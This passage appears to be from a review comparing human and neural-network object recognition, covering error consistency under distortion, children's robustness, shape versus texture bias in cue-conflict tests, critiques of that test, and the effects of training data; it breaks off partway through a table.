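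The prediction failed, as there was no sign of an early stage at which people and networks fail on the same images. At 8 milliseconds, people could only guess, and kappa was about 0. It then rose with viewing time but never exceeded about 0.4, the value found in earlier work. At 17 milliseconds, people were already more consistent with each other than with the networks. Some feedback may still have taken place, since Klein and colleagues estimate that the brain had up to 200 milliseconds for it.

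In this experiment, unequal accuracy can't explain why people and the newer networks had so few errors in common. At the longest viewing time, people classified 91% of the noisy images and 87% of the blurred ones correctly, and the newer networks averaged about 87% and 83%. At those accuracies, kappa could have reached roughly 0.8.

People might also agree with each other only because some images have bad labels. If a photograph labelled "car" mostly shows a boat, everyone will make the same "error". In the 2018 data, Klein and colleagues found that at least 74 of the 788 undistorted images that someone had misclassified were ambiguous or had a similar problem. But when they removed such images from the undistorted part of the 2021 data, the average kappa between people fell only from 0.43 to 0.40.

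### Children

Adults have seen far more images than most networks, so their robustness might simply come from long practice. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested this with 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15, nine adults and five networks. They turned the test into a game for the children. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, and the child then had unlimited time to point to one of 16 icons on a sheet. Some children saw images with salt-and-pepper noise, and others saw images with eidolon distortions.

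Robustness doesn't seem to depend on the amount of practice, which would have made it low in young children and steadily higher with age. The 4- to 6-year-olds were already more accurate on distorted images than the networks trained only on ImageNet. They did worse than adults overall, mainly because they didn't know some of the categories well. For example, they recognised 36% of undistorted clocks, against 97% for adults. Relative to their own accuracy on undistorted images, they lost about as much accuracy to distortion as adults did, or only slightly more.

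Children also failed on many of the same distorted images as adults. The average kappa between people of different age groups was 0.361, against 0.127 between people and networks. Consistency between people rose as the noise got stronger. Consistency was low even between networks, with an average kappa of at most 0.18 in the noise experiment. That differs from the 2020 result, perhaps because these five networks had trained on very different collections, from 1.3 million to 3.6 billion images. These kappa values are rather imprecise because children could stop early and some pairs had as few as 20 images in common.

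Huber and colleagues estimated how much each age group had seen by multiplying the total time a person has been awake by the number of fixations (brief pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second. The rate was about 2.6 per second for the youngest group and 3.4 for adults. By this count, 13- to 15-year-olds have had about 779 million fixations. SWAG, the one network that was about as robust as this age group, processed 7.2 billion images in training, roughly ten times as many. The true difference is probably larger, because successive fixations often land on nearly the same scene.

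This estimate is rough and depends on how images are counted. If repeated showings of the same training photograph don't count, one of the other networks needed about as many images as a 6- or 7-year-old of similar robustness. A child's experience also differs in kind from a set of web photographs, because it is continuous, it comes with touch and sound, and the child chooses where to look. Evolution may also have prepared the human visual system in ways that a count of fixations leaves out. Still, the number of images seen is unlikely to explain human robustness by itself. It also doesn't explain which images people get wrong, since a 5-year-old has seen much less than an adult but fails on many of the same ones.

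### Easy images, hard images and the same wrong answer

A model might fail like people on mildly distorted images and quite differently on strongly distorted ones, and a single average over all distortions would hide this. Xu and colleagues therefore sorted the conditions of the 2021 benchmark by how hard they were for people, using the scale $\Delta$ described earlier. They then divided the scores into four ranges with a standard clustering method. The easiest range contained undistorted and barely distorted images, the second mild distortion, and the third strong distortion. People were at chance in the fourth, so Xu and colleagues left it out when they ranked the models.

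They also added a second measure. Error consistency ignores what the wrong answers were. If two observers both misclassify a cat, it makes no difference whether both answer "dog" or one answers "dog" and the other "oven". Misclassification agreement covers this. It uses only the images that both observers got wrong:

$$MA = \frac{\tilde{p}_o - \tilde{p}_e}{1 - \tilde{p}_e}$$

Here $\tilde{p}_o$ is the share of these images on which both gave the same wrong answer. The share expected by chance, $\tilde{p}_e$, depends on how often each observer gives each answer. Suppose two observers are both wrong on 50 images and give the same wrong answer on 20 of them, while chance would produce 5 such matches. The score is $(0.4 - 0.1)/(1 - 0.1)$, or about 0.33.

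Under mild distortion, people tended to fail on the same images and often gave the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues think that a mild distortion can hide the true category while suggesting a particular false one. As distortion grew stronger, people agreed less on both, and agreement on the wrong answers fell faster. With strongly reduced contrast, people largely agreed on which images were too hard, but their wrong answers had little in common, presumably because they could see almost nothing and guessed.

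Xu and colleagues then ranked 31 models by averaging the two measures for each model and dividing the result by the same average for pairs of people. Among CNNs, vision transformers and vision-language models, vision transformers matched people least well under mild distortion, and CNNs matched them least well under strong distortion. (The paper's introduction swaps CNNs and vision transformers, but its statistical tests and abstract support the order given here.) No model came close to matching people as well as people matched each other.

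The CNNs' error consistency with people fell steeply, to nearly zero under strong blur and strong noise. This fits the 2018 finding that CNNs assign almost every image to a single category, such as bottle, once the noise is strong enough. Whether the network is right then depends mostly on whether the image belongs to that category, which has little to do with what makes an image hard for a person.

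It is less clear that the designs cause these differences. The CNNs and most of the transformers were trained only on ImageNet, while the vision-language models were trained on much larger collections of images with text. Their good match with people in both ranges could come from the language, the extra images or both. Accuracy may matter too, because unequal accuracy limits kappa, and dividing by the human score doesn't remove that limit. Transformers were typically more accurate than CNNs on the easiest images, and CNNs lost most of their accuracy under strong blur, so each family may have scored low partly because its accuracy was far from people's.

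## Do networks go by texture where people go by shape?

CNNs trained on ImageNet mostly go by texture. On cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin, they usually answer with the texture's category, while people almost always answer with the shape's. Many newer models choose the shape more often than the texture, but still less often than people do. Greater shape bias has not reliably made networks more robust, so reliance on shape no longer looks like a simple explanation of why people cope so well with distorted images.

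### A cat with elephant skin

Until about 2018, the usual account was that CNNs recognise objects by shape. Early layers detect edges, later layers combine edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers combine parts into objects such as cars. But CNNs did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape and drop its texture, and they still recognised pictures in which researchers had destroyed the overall shape and kept the texture. A simple classifier given only texture statistics from inside a CNN was almost as accurate as the whole CNN.

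Geirhos and colleagues first compared people and four CNNs on images with little or no texture. Both recognised nearly all of the original photographs and their greyscale versions. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on edge drawings. But these images also look unlike ImageNet photographs, so the networks may have failed because the images were unfamiliar. A better test needed fairly natural-looking images that combined the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another.

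Geirhos and colleagues made these images with style transfer, which uses a trained CNN to measure the layout and the texture of a picture separately. For layout, it records how strongly each filter responds at each position. For texture, it records which filters respond together, added up over the whole picture:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

Here $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$. Adding over all positions removes the information about where anything was and leaves a description of the surface. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step until its layout resembles that of a cat photograph and its values of $G$ resemble those of a close-up of elephant skin. The result is a cat with grey, wrinkled skin.

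Geirhos and colleagues made the images from 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of the 16 categories, and 48 texture images, three for each category. Animal textures were patches of skin or fur. A single bottle has no comparable texture, so for bottles and most other man-made objects they used pictures of many such objects side by side. They kept only photographs and textures that all four networks classified correctly. There are 256 ways to pair a shape category with a texture category, and they made five images for each pair, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same category, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture, so only 1,200 images contain a conflict.

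Ten people classified all of the images in the usual laboratory set-up. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, $n_s$, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Suppose a network gives the shape's category for 240 of the 1,200 images, the texture's category for 720, and some other category for the remaining 240. Its shape bias is $240/(240 + 720)$, or 25%, because the 240 other answers don't count. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, dispute both this scoring method and the images.

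| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---:|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top answer was Indian elephant, at 63.9%. Its next two were a lemur and a black swan.

People might have gone by shape only because they thought that was the task, so Geirhos and colleagues gave the same images to two more groups of ten. The group told to go by shape answered almost exactly like people given neutral instructions, and the group told to ignore the shape and click on the texture still showed a substantial shape bias.

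Other CNNs, including one trained on a different collection of photographs, also favoured texture. When Geirhos and colleagues instead set shape against texture by filling an object's silhouette with a texture, people again went by shape, but the networks leaned less towards texture than before. The exact percentages for networks therefore depend partly on how the images are made.

### Recognising objects from small patches

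Baker and colleagues (2018) had independently reached a similar view, which they stated in the title of their paper, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*.

Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks that could not use an object's overall shape. These networks, called BagNets, have the design of ResNet-50, except that each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image. A BagNet can combine evidence from many patches, but it cannot use the arrangement of distant parts, such as a head at one end of a body and a tail at the other. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, less than 0.2% of the picture, a BagNet had the right label among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, it reached 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

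So a network can do well on ImageNet without using the shapes of objects. This suggests why ordinary CNNs might rely on texture. Training rewards correct labels, and if small patches are enough to get most labels right, learning shapes as well would improve a network's accuracy only a little. The result doesn't prove that ordinary CNNs ignore shape, because they can use the whole picture.

### Training on repainted photographs

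If the training images cause networks to rely on texture, a network should learn to use shape once texture stops being informative. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by redrawing every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A cat is as likely as a truck to have the surface of a watercolour, so the surface carries almost no information about the label, while the large outlines survive. They used a different style-transfer method from the one used to make the test images, so that a network couldn't do well merely by getting used to one method's quirks.

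The BagNets provide a check that this worked. The table gives top-five accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image.

| Largest patch the network can use | ImageNet photographs | Repainted photographs |
|---|---:|---:|
| No such limit (ResNet-50) | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Small patches are nearly useless for classifying the repainted photographs in Stylized-ImageNet, so a network has to combine information from across the picture. An ordinary ResNet-50 can do this. Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%, which shows that CNNs can classify by shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, likewise found that CNNs trained on images whose shape and texture conflict learn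 to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture.

The network trained on the repainted photographs of Stylized-ImageNet reached 82.6% top-five accuracy on ordinary photographs, while a network trained only on ordinary photographs reached 16.4% on repainted ones. The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because Geirhos and colleagues started the Stylized-ImageNet training from a network that had already learned from ordinary photographs.

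The retrained network was also more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on almost all of the distortions from the earlier Tübingen experiments, and on some it came close to people, although it had trained on none of them. By contrast, the 2018 networks trained on one kind of noise had failed on another. The retrained network did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 only on blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges.

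They concluded that a shape-based representation makes a network more robust, and that it might explain human robustness too. The reasoning is that rain, snow and noise easily spoil a surface pattern but leave the object's outline much the same.

### Does shape bias make a network robust?

This conclusion is uncertain because training on repainted photographs raises shape bias and also makes the training images far more varied. Either change could produce the robustness.

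Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on repainted photographs only and another on repainted and ordinary photographs together. They then gave a copy of the second network extra training on ordinary photographs alone. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, later measured all three networks on the same system. The corrupted images in the table come from ImageNet-C, and accuracy counts only each network's first answer.

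| Training images for ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary photographs | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% |
| Repainted only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| Both together | 35% | 74.6% | 46.9% |
| Both, then ordinary only | 20% | 76.7% | 43.6% |

The network with by far the most shape bias did slightly worse on corrupted images than the ordinary one. The network in the last row had no more shape bias than the ordinary one, yet it was more robust. It also scored higher on a standard test of object detection (finding objects in a scene and drawing boxes around them), with 75.1 against the ordinary network's 70.7. Geirhos and colleagues named this network Shape-ResNet and credited its gains to shape, but its shape bias is too low to explain them.

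This can be partly answered. The network trained only on repainted photographs was less accurate to begin with, but it kept 66% of its ordinary accuracy on corrupted images, while the ordinary network kept 54%. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare networks that are equally accurate on clean photographs but differ in shape bias and in the variety of their training images.

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) trained such networks using a small CNN and 20 ImageNet classes. All their networks classified about 87% of clean photographs correctly. To strengthen shape without adding variety, they turned the training photographs into edge maps, which are two-tone line drawings. They also repainted the edge maps, and blended repainted edge maps with the original photographs. Each of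 these networks later also trained on ordinary photographs.

They tested for shape bias on 100 cue-conflict images whose shape and texture categories were both among the 20 classes. The shape bias below is calculated from their counts.

| Main training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
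| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps greatly increased shape bias but did not improve robustness. The most robust network had less shape bias than the one trained on edge maps. The robust networks were the ones trained on repainted images. All four scored above 71%, while the other two networks scored below 65%. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles produces the robustness, and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as those from paintings.

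Mummadi and colleagues describe the network trained on edge maps as having more shape bias than the one trained on repainted photographs. It did give more shape answers, 46 against 34, but the order is reversed by the usual ratio. As further evidence, they found that cutting pictures into squares and shuffling them hurt the edge-map network more. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this ranking, because the edge-map network has much more shape bias than the ordinary one by either measure.

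Geirhos and colleagues could still object that a line drawing is a poor stand-in for shape, by which they meant all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. A network that relies on thin, clean lines may be fragile simply because noise adds false lines and blur removes real ones. This objection is reasonable, and the experiment can't rule out a benefit from using shape in some other way. But the objection doesn't explain why the blended images, with a shape bias of only 63%, gave the best result.

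Another experiment by Mummadi and colleagues suggests that an ordinary CNN already contains much of what it needs to handle blur and classify by shape. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs, froze its filters, and retrained only the settings that scale and shift the filters' responses. Retraining on blurred images raised accuracy under blur from 43.0% to 77.3%, and retraining on repainted photographs roughly doubled the number of shape answers, from 63 to 130 out of 400. The original network apparently had filters for shape but gave them little weight.

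### Forty-eight networks with one design

Gavrikov and Keuper asked more broadly whether shape bias predicts how well a network generalises. They compared 48 ResNet-50 networks, all trained only on ImageNet photographs, that differed only in how they were trained. Earlier studies had often mixed network designs, so a correlation between shape bias and robustness could have come from differences in design.

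The clearest pattern, contrary to the original claim, was that networks with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on corrupted images did not consistently rise or fall with shape bias. The network that did best on them classified 59.5% correctly and had a shape bias of 52%. But the network that was most accurate on ordinary photographs had a shape bias of only 17%, lower than the standard ResNet-50, and it classified 50.0% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 41.1% for the ResNet-50. A network trained to resist strong adversarial changes had a shape bias of 72% but classified just 28.8% of corrupted images correctly.

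Shape bias was moderately linked to accuracy on sketches, cartoons and repainted photographs, at least among networks without adversarial training. This makes sense because the usual texture is missing or wrong in such pictures. Noise and blur are different because they can damage outlines as well as surfaces.

These are correlations, and Gavrikov and Keuper don't claim to have shown that shape bias is useless. It might help in combination with something else. But the evidence does rule out the claim that raising a network's shape bias is enough to make it robust in general. People may still be robust partly because they use shape, which none of these network experiments tests.

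### Newer models and the wording of the question

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) still lists texture bias among the weaknesses of networks trained only on images with category labels. But many current systems learn from images and text together, and these go by shape more often.

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the cue-conflict images to a wide range of vision-language models that answer in words. In one version of the test, the model chose from a lettered list of the 16 categories. In another, it wrote a short description, which a separate program matched to the nearest category. Shape bias averaged 63.9% with descriptions and 61.6% with the list, where individual models ranged from 53% to 74%. CLIP, which supplies the image-processing part of many of these models,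 scored about 60%.

All of these models fell well short of the human score of 96%. The only models known to reach the human level at the time were image generators that researchers had adapted to classify pictures. The vision-language models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so these scores may not hold for the best models of 2026.

A model that takes instructions has no single shape bias, because its score changes with the wording of the question. Gavrikov and colleagues asked some of the models to identify either the shape or the texture in the picture. They also had a language model repeatedly write new instructions, using the scores as feedback, to push the answers as far as possible toward shape or texture. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the wording, with little change in how often the model named one of the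 two correct categories. Instructions to use texture usually had more effect than instructions to use shape, perhaps because the models already used shape by default. The automatic search used the same images as the final test, so its prompts might work less well on new images.

The wording can affect the answer only if information about both cues reaches the part of the model that produces the answer. In the models that Gavrikov and colleagues could examine, that part assigned nearly all the confidence to one option. In one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers included both the shape's category and the texture's only 17.7% of the time. The second most probable answer was usually an unrelated category.

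People respond to instructions in a similar way. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, the group given neutral instructions had a shape bias of 96%. The group told to go by texture had a shape bias of about 70%, so it still chose the shape more than twice as often as the texture. The difference of about 26 percentage points is close to the 23 points between InternVL-Chat's two extremes.

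## Can the test with conflicting shape and texture be trusted?

The cue-conflict test is good evidence that people and standard CNNs answer differently when shape and texture disagree, but poor evidence that those networks depend on texture when they classify ordinary photographs. Its score, shape bias, is also a bad measure of how well a network can use shape. Critics have found faults in the images, the way people gave their answers and the score, some much more serious than others.

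### The images

The style transfer used to make cue-conflict images copies colours along with texture, and often pieces of outline too. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a boat with the "texture" of chairs, in which parts of the chairs' contours survive. Geirhos and colleagues had allowed for this by counting any region with uniform statistics as a texture, even one made of many small objects. Still, a network that answers "bottle" to a texture of bottles may have recognised the small bottles by their shape. The objection holds for most of the man-made objects but is weaker for fur and skin.

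The shape in a cue-conflict image is also easier to recognise than the texture. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both categories in each image, and they got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. In the original experiment, people had recognised almost all the texture pictures on their own, so the textures seem to become harder to recognise when style transfer applies them to another object. This slightly weakens the finding that people go by shape, since on many images they may have done so only because they couldn't identify the texture.

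The texture covers the background as well as the object. A CNN adds up evidence from the whole image, which favours a texture that is everywhere over a shape in one place. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested this by fading the background to white in steps. They gave each network three images: a reference, one with the same shape and another texture, and one with the same texture and another shape. They then checked which of the last two had a representation closer to that of the reference. With the original backgrounds, a standard ResNet-50 chose the shape match about 2% of the time. With a white background, it chose the shape match slightly more often than the texture match, and a vision transformer and CLIP chose the shape match 70 to 80% of the time.

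One reason for caution is that an untrained ResNet-50 also chose strongly by shape, presumably because the matching shapes covered the same pixels. But when Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, the trained networks still chose shape more often than texture. With unfamiliar shapes and textures, some networks went back to choosing texture when the objects were large.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) also removed the background texture and found that shape bias rose substantially across 86 models. For an ordinary network, this raised shape bias about as much as training on repainted photographs did. So the background explains a good part of the networks' low scores, but it doesn't explain why they differ from people, who saw the same backgrounds and still went by shape.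 Networks may be worse than people at separating an object from its surroundings, which would be a different problem from preferring texture.

People answered by clicking on silhouette icons. Someone who noticed both a cat and elephant skin might have clicked on the cat because its icon looked like the image. The group that Geirhos and colleagues told to go by texture used the same icons, so its results can't show whether this happened. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their own experiment, but not with cue-conflict images, and the size of the effect is unknown. Even if 96% overstates the human preference for shape, the preference is real, because it also appears in experiments without icons. Tartaglini and colleagues point to older experiments in which children are shown a new object and told its name. From about the age of two, they extend the name to solid objects of the same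 shape rather than the same size, colour or texture.

### The score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a network recognises anything. Kim and colleagues compare a network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% with one that gets 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%. The ratio also rises when a network gets worse at recognising texture without getting better at recognising shape, as the results for adversarial training below show.

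The test also counts only the network's best answer within the 16 categories, ignoring any other answer, such as "rabbit". People had to choose from the same 16. Across the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested, the restricted answer matched the shape on 20% of images and the texture on 30%. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the figures were 4% and 21%, so most of the shape answers credited to these networks were not their top answers. The restriction therefore makes CNNs look better at recognizing shape than they are, and removing it doesn't weaken the evidence that they are biased towards texture. It makes little difference for ResNet-50, whose shape bias is 22% with the restriction and a little under 20% without it.

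The choice of categories is harder to defend. The Tübingen group had picked them for experiments on distortion, where large, rigid objects with clear outlines are useful. Boats and cars have plain surfaces that give little help in identifying them.

### Preferring a cue and depending on it

A network can rely on texture when shape and texture conflict and still recognize objects without it. Suppose a network has some filters that respond to the outline of a cat and others that respond to fur, and the fur response is stronger. It labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant" every time, so its shape bias is 0%. But if the fur in an ordinary photograph of a cat is smoothed away, the network still labels it "cat", because the outline remains and no other texture conflicts with it.

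Burgert and colleagues measured dependence, which they call reliance, by weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. They took 50 photographs from each of the 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt global shape, meaning the overall outline and layout, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, meaning the form of parts such as an ear or a wheel, they shuffled a 6 by 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
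- To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and then chose one of the 16 names or clicked "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

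| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |
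| EfficientNet, a CNN | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy when texture is weakened, but its accuracy collapses when local shape is lost. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 also evidently doesn't work like the BagNets, which can classify ImageNet photographs from 33-pixel patches. If it did, it would have been much more accurate on images cut into 37-pixel pieces and shuffled, since each piece was intact.

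The comparison between texture and shape is uneven, though. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Even a network that used both cues equally should therefore lose more performance from the shuffle.

Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges. As a control, Burgert and colleagues laid the grid lines from a shuffled picture over the unshuffled one. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% on unshuffled pictures with the lines added and 7% on shuffled pictures. The lines alone lower the score a great deal, though shuffling lowers it much further. The newer training recipe includes pictures with pieces of other pictures pasted in, so some of its gain on shuffled images may come from training on similar images.

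There are two further reasons for caution. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, which may not be typical of the images networks are given. Removing one cue at a time also underestimates the importance of any cue that another cue can replace. If fur and outline are each enough for "cat", removing either one doesn't change the answer, even though the network uses both. The 80% therefore shows that this ResNet-50 can often classify images with less texture, but not that texture contributes little when it is present.

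Some of the pattern holds beyond the 800 photographs. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the standard network kept on average 62% of its accuracy when texture was weakened and 24% when local shape was disrupted. Disrupting local shape reduced accuracy more in 88% of the classes. But the features a CNN depends on vary with what it has to learn. The same design depended much more on texture when trained on satellite pictures, and colour often mattered most on medical images.

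### New images with one cue at a time

Kim and colleagues still compared shape with texture but used different images and a different score. They define texture as a pattern that repeats consistently in patches of various sizes, as in a honeycomb, and shape as geometric structure, global or local, that doesn't repeat. For example, an iPod and a comic book have similar rectangular outlines but different local structure.

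Their set, REFINED-BIAS, has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. Kim and colleagues collected 300 pictures for each category, mostly from the web. A program makes a shape image by cutting out the object, blurring its interior to suppress the texture and drawing the remaining contours as white lines on black. It makes a texture image by cropping patches from inside the object, away from the edges, and rearranging them. The researchers then removed bad examples by hand, though their main results were the same without this step.

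An online survey tested the images on 88 people, 66 for the new set and 22 for the old one. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, as error consistency does, but covers many raters at once.

| Images | Accuracy, shape | Accuracy, texture | Agreement, shape | Agreement, texture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cue-conflict | 78% | 42% | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| REFINED-BIAS | 99% | 87% | 0.98 | 0.80 |

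The new images are clearly easier to read, but participants also had an easier task with them. Each new image contains one cue, from a category chosen for having a distinctive cue, whereas participants had to find two categories in every old image.

For the score, Kim and colleagues rank all 1,000 classes by the network's output and note the rank $r_i$ of the correct one for each image $i$. The network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of the reciprocals:

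$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A network scores 1 for ranking the correct class first, 0.5 for ranking it second and 0.01 for ranking it hundredth. Each network gets separate scores for shape and texture, so it can do well or badly on both. The table compares the old and new scores for five ResNet-50 networks.

| Training | Old shape bias | New shape score | New texture score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
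| Ordinary photographs | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary and repainted photographs | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Both, then ordinary only | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Newer recipe | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The adversarially trained network has the highest shape bias of the five on the old measure but the lowest shape score on the new one. The network trained with the newer recipe has the lowest shape bias, yet it scores best on both shape and texture. The standard ResNet-50, which supposedly relies on texture, scores almost the same on both cues.

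The third row shows Shape-ResNet, whose shape bias had seemed too low to explain its robustness. The new score suggests that it did get better at using shape, so shape may have contributed to its robustness after all. The varied styles in its training images remain an equally good explanation.

The new images also changed the conclusions about accuracy. On the old images, texture bias was associated with higher ImageNet accuracy when researchers varied the training of a ResNet-50, but shape bias was associated with higher accuracy when they varied the network design. On the new images, shape preference was associated with higher accuracy in both comparisons. Among the 32 ResNet-50 networks, the more accurate ones also tended to score higher on both shape and texture, which the old ratio could not have shown.

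REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its images contain no conflicts between shape and texture, so it measures what a network can do with each cue alone and doesn't directly measure which cue the network follows when both are present. The shape and texture scores come from different categories, which makes "almost exactly even" less meaningful than it sounds. The shape images are white lines on black, unlike photographs, so a high shape score may partly reflect an ability to handle unusual images. Kim and colleagues validated the set by checking that it gave the results they expected, such as more shape preference after training on repainted images and no change after adversarial training. Those expectations are reasonable, but meeting them doesn't show that the benchmark is right.

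### The arrangement of the parts

None of this shows whether a network can use the overall arrangement of an object's parts. Doshi and colleagues tested that directly with picture puzzles. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a model can't tell them apart by counting local patterns. A model scores a point only if it recognises both animals in a pair. There are nine possible animals, so guessing succeeds about 1% of the time.

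ResNet-50 scored 17%, and BagNets scored between 1% and 6%. The best models scored nearly as high as people. Training on repainted photographs and adversarial training both raised shape bias a lot but barely raised this score. Inside ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same pieces had more similar representations than two pictures of the same animal, all the way to the last layer.

Networks of similar design can score very differently. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored only 24%, while one of the same size trained on images with text scored 78%, though their ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same. Doshi and colleagues blocked the exchange of information between distant patches in the middle layers of DINOv2, a high-scoring transformer trained without labels, and its score fell sharply. Blocking exchange between neighbouring patches made little difference.

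Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, reached a similar view with another task. They showed an ordinary photograph beside two scrambled versions that kept its local patterns, and the observer had to pick the odd one out. People were right 85.5% of the time and a standard ResNet-50 69.4%. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs scored 52.6%, despite its high shape bias. One transformer, trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, scored 93.7%, higher than people. The task requires noticing that the structure differs but not recognising the object, so it is weaker evidence about classification than the puzzles are.

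People don't need the overall arrangement to classify ordinary photographs either, since they kept 97% of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled the 3 by 3 grid. But they can use it when the image has little other information left, which a standard ResNet-50 mostly can't do.

### How to word the claim

Part of the dispute is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local textures with global shapes, so much of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape would count as texture for them. Geirhos and colleagues also attributed the texture bias of CNNs to the ImageNet photographs rather than to the networks' design.

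CNNs trained in the standard way on ImageNet usually follow local patterns, including small pieces of shape, when these conflict with an object's overall shape, and they are poor at recognising objects from the arrangement of parts alone. This description is more accurate than the broader claim that networks are biased towards texture. In ordinary photographs, the evidence so far suggests that these CNNs don't depend more on texture than on shape.

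## Do training data, learning objective or image blur explain the difference?

Changing the training images can make a texture-biased network classify mostly by shape, while changing the network's design usually has little effect. Image generators used as classifiers have a human-like shape bias, and one of them makes unusually human-like errors. But an ordinary vision-language model's errors are even more human-like when its test images are slightly blurred. The learning objective (what training rewards) still seems to matter somewhat. In a controlled experiment from 2026, networks trained partly to model images matched people better than networks trained only on labels.

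### Crops, colours and noise

In 2020 the standard way to train on ImageNet was with random crops, each covering 8% to 100% of a photograph and enlarged to the usual size. A small crop of a cat may show only fur, so the network has to learn to label it without the outline. For *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained four CNNs twice, once on random crops and once on the centre of each photograph. All four had more shape bias with central crops. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

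They also distorted the colours of half the training images, blurred them or added noise. Each change raised shape bias a little, and the gains added up. In the table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy, ordinary photographs |
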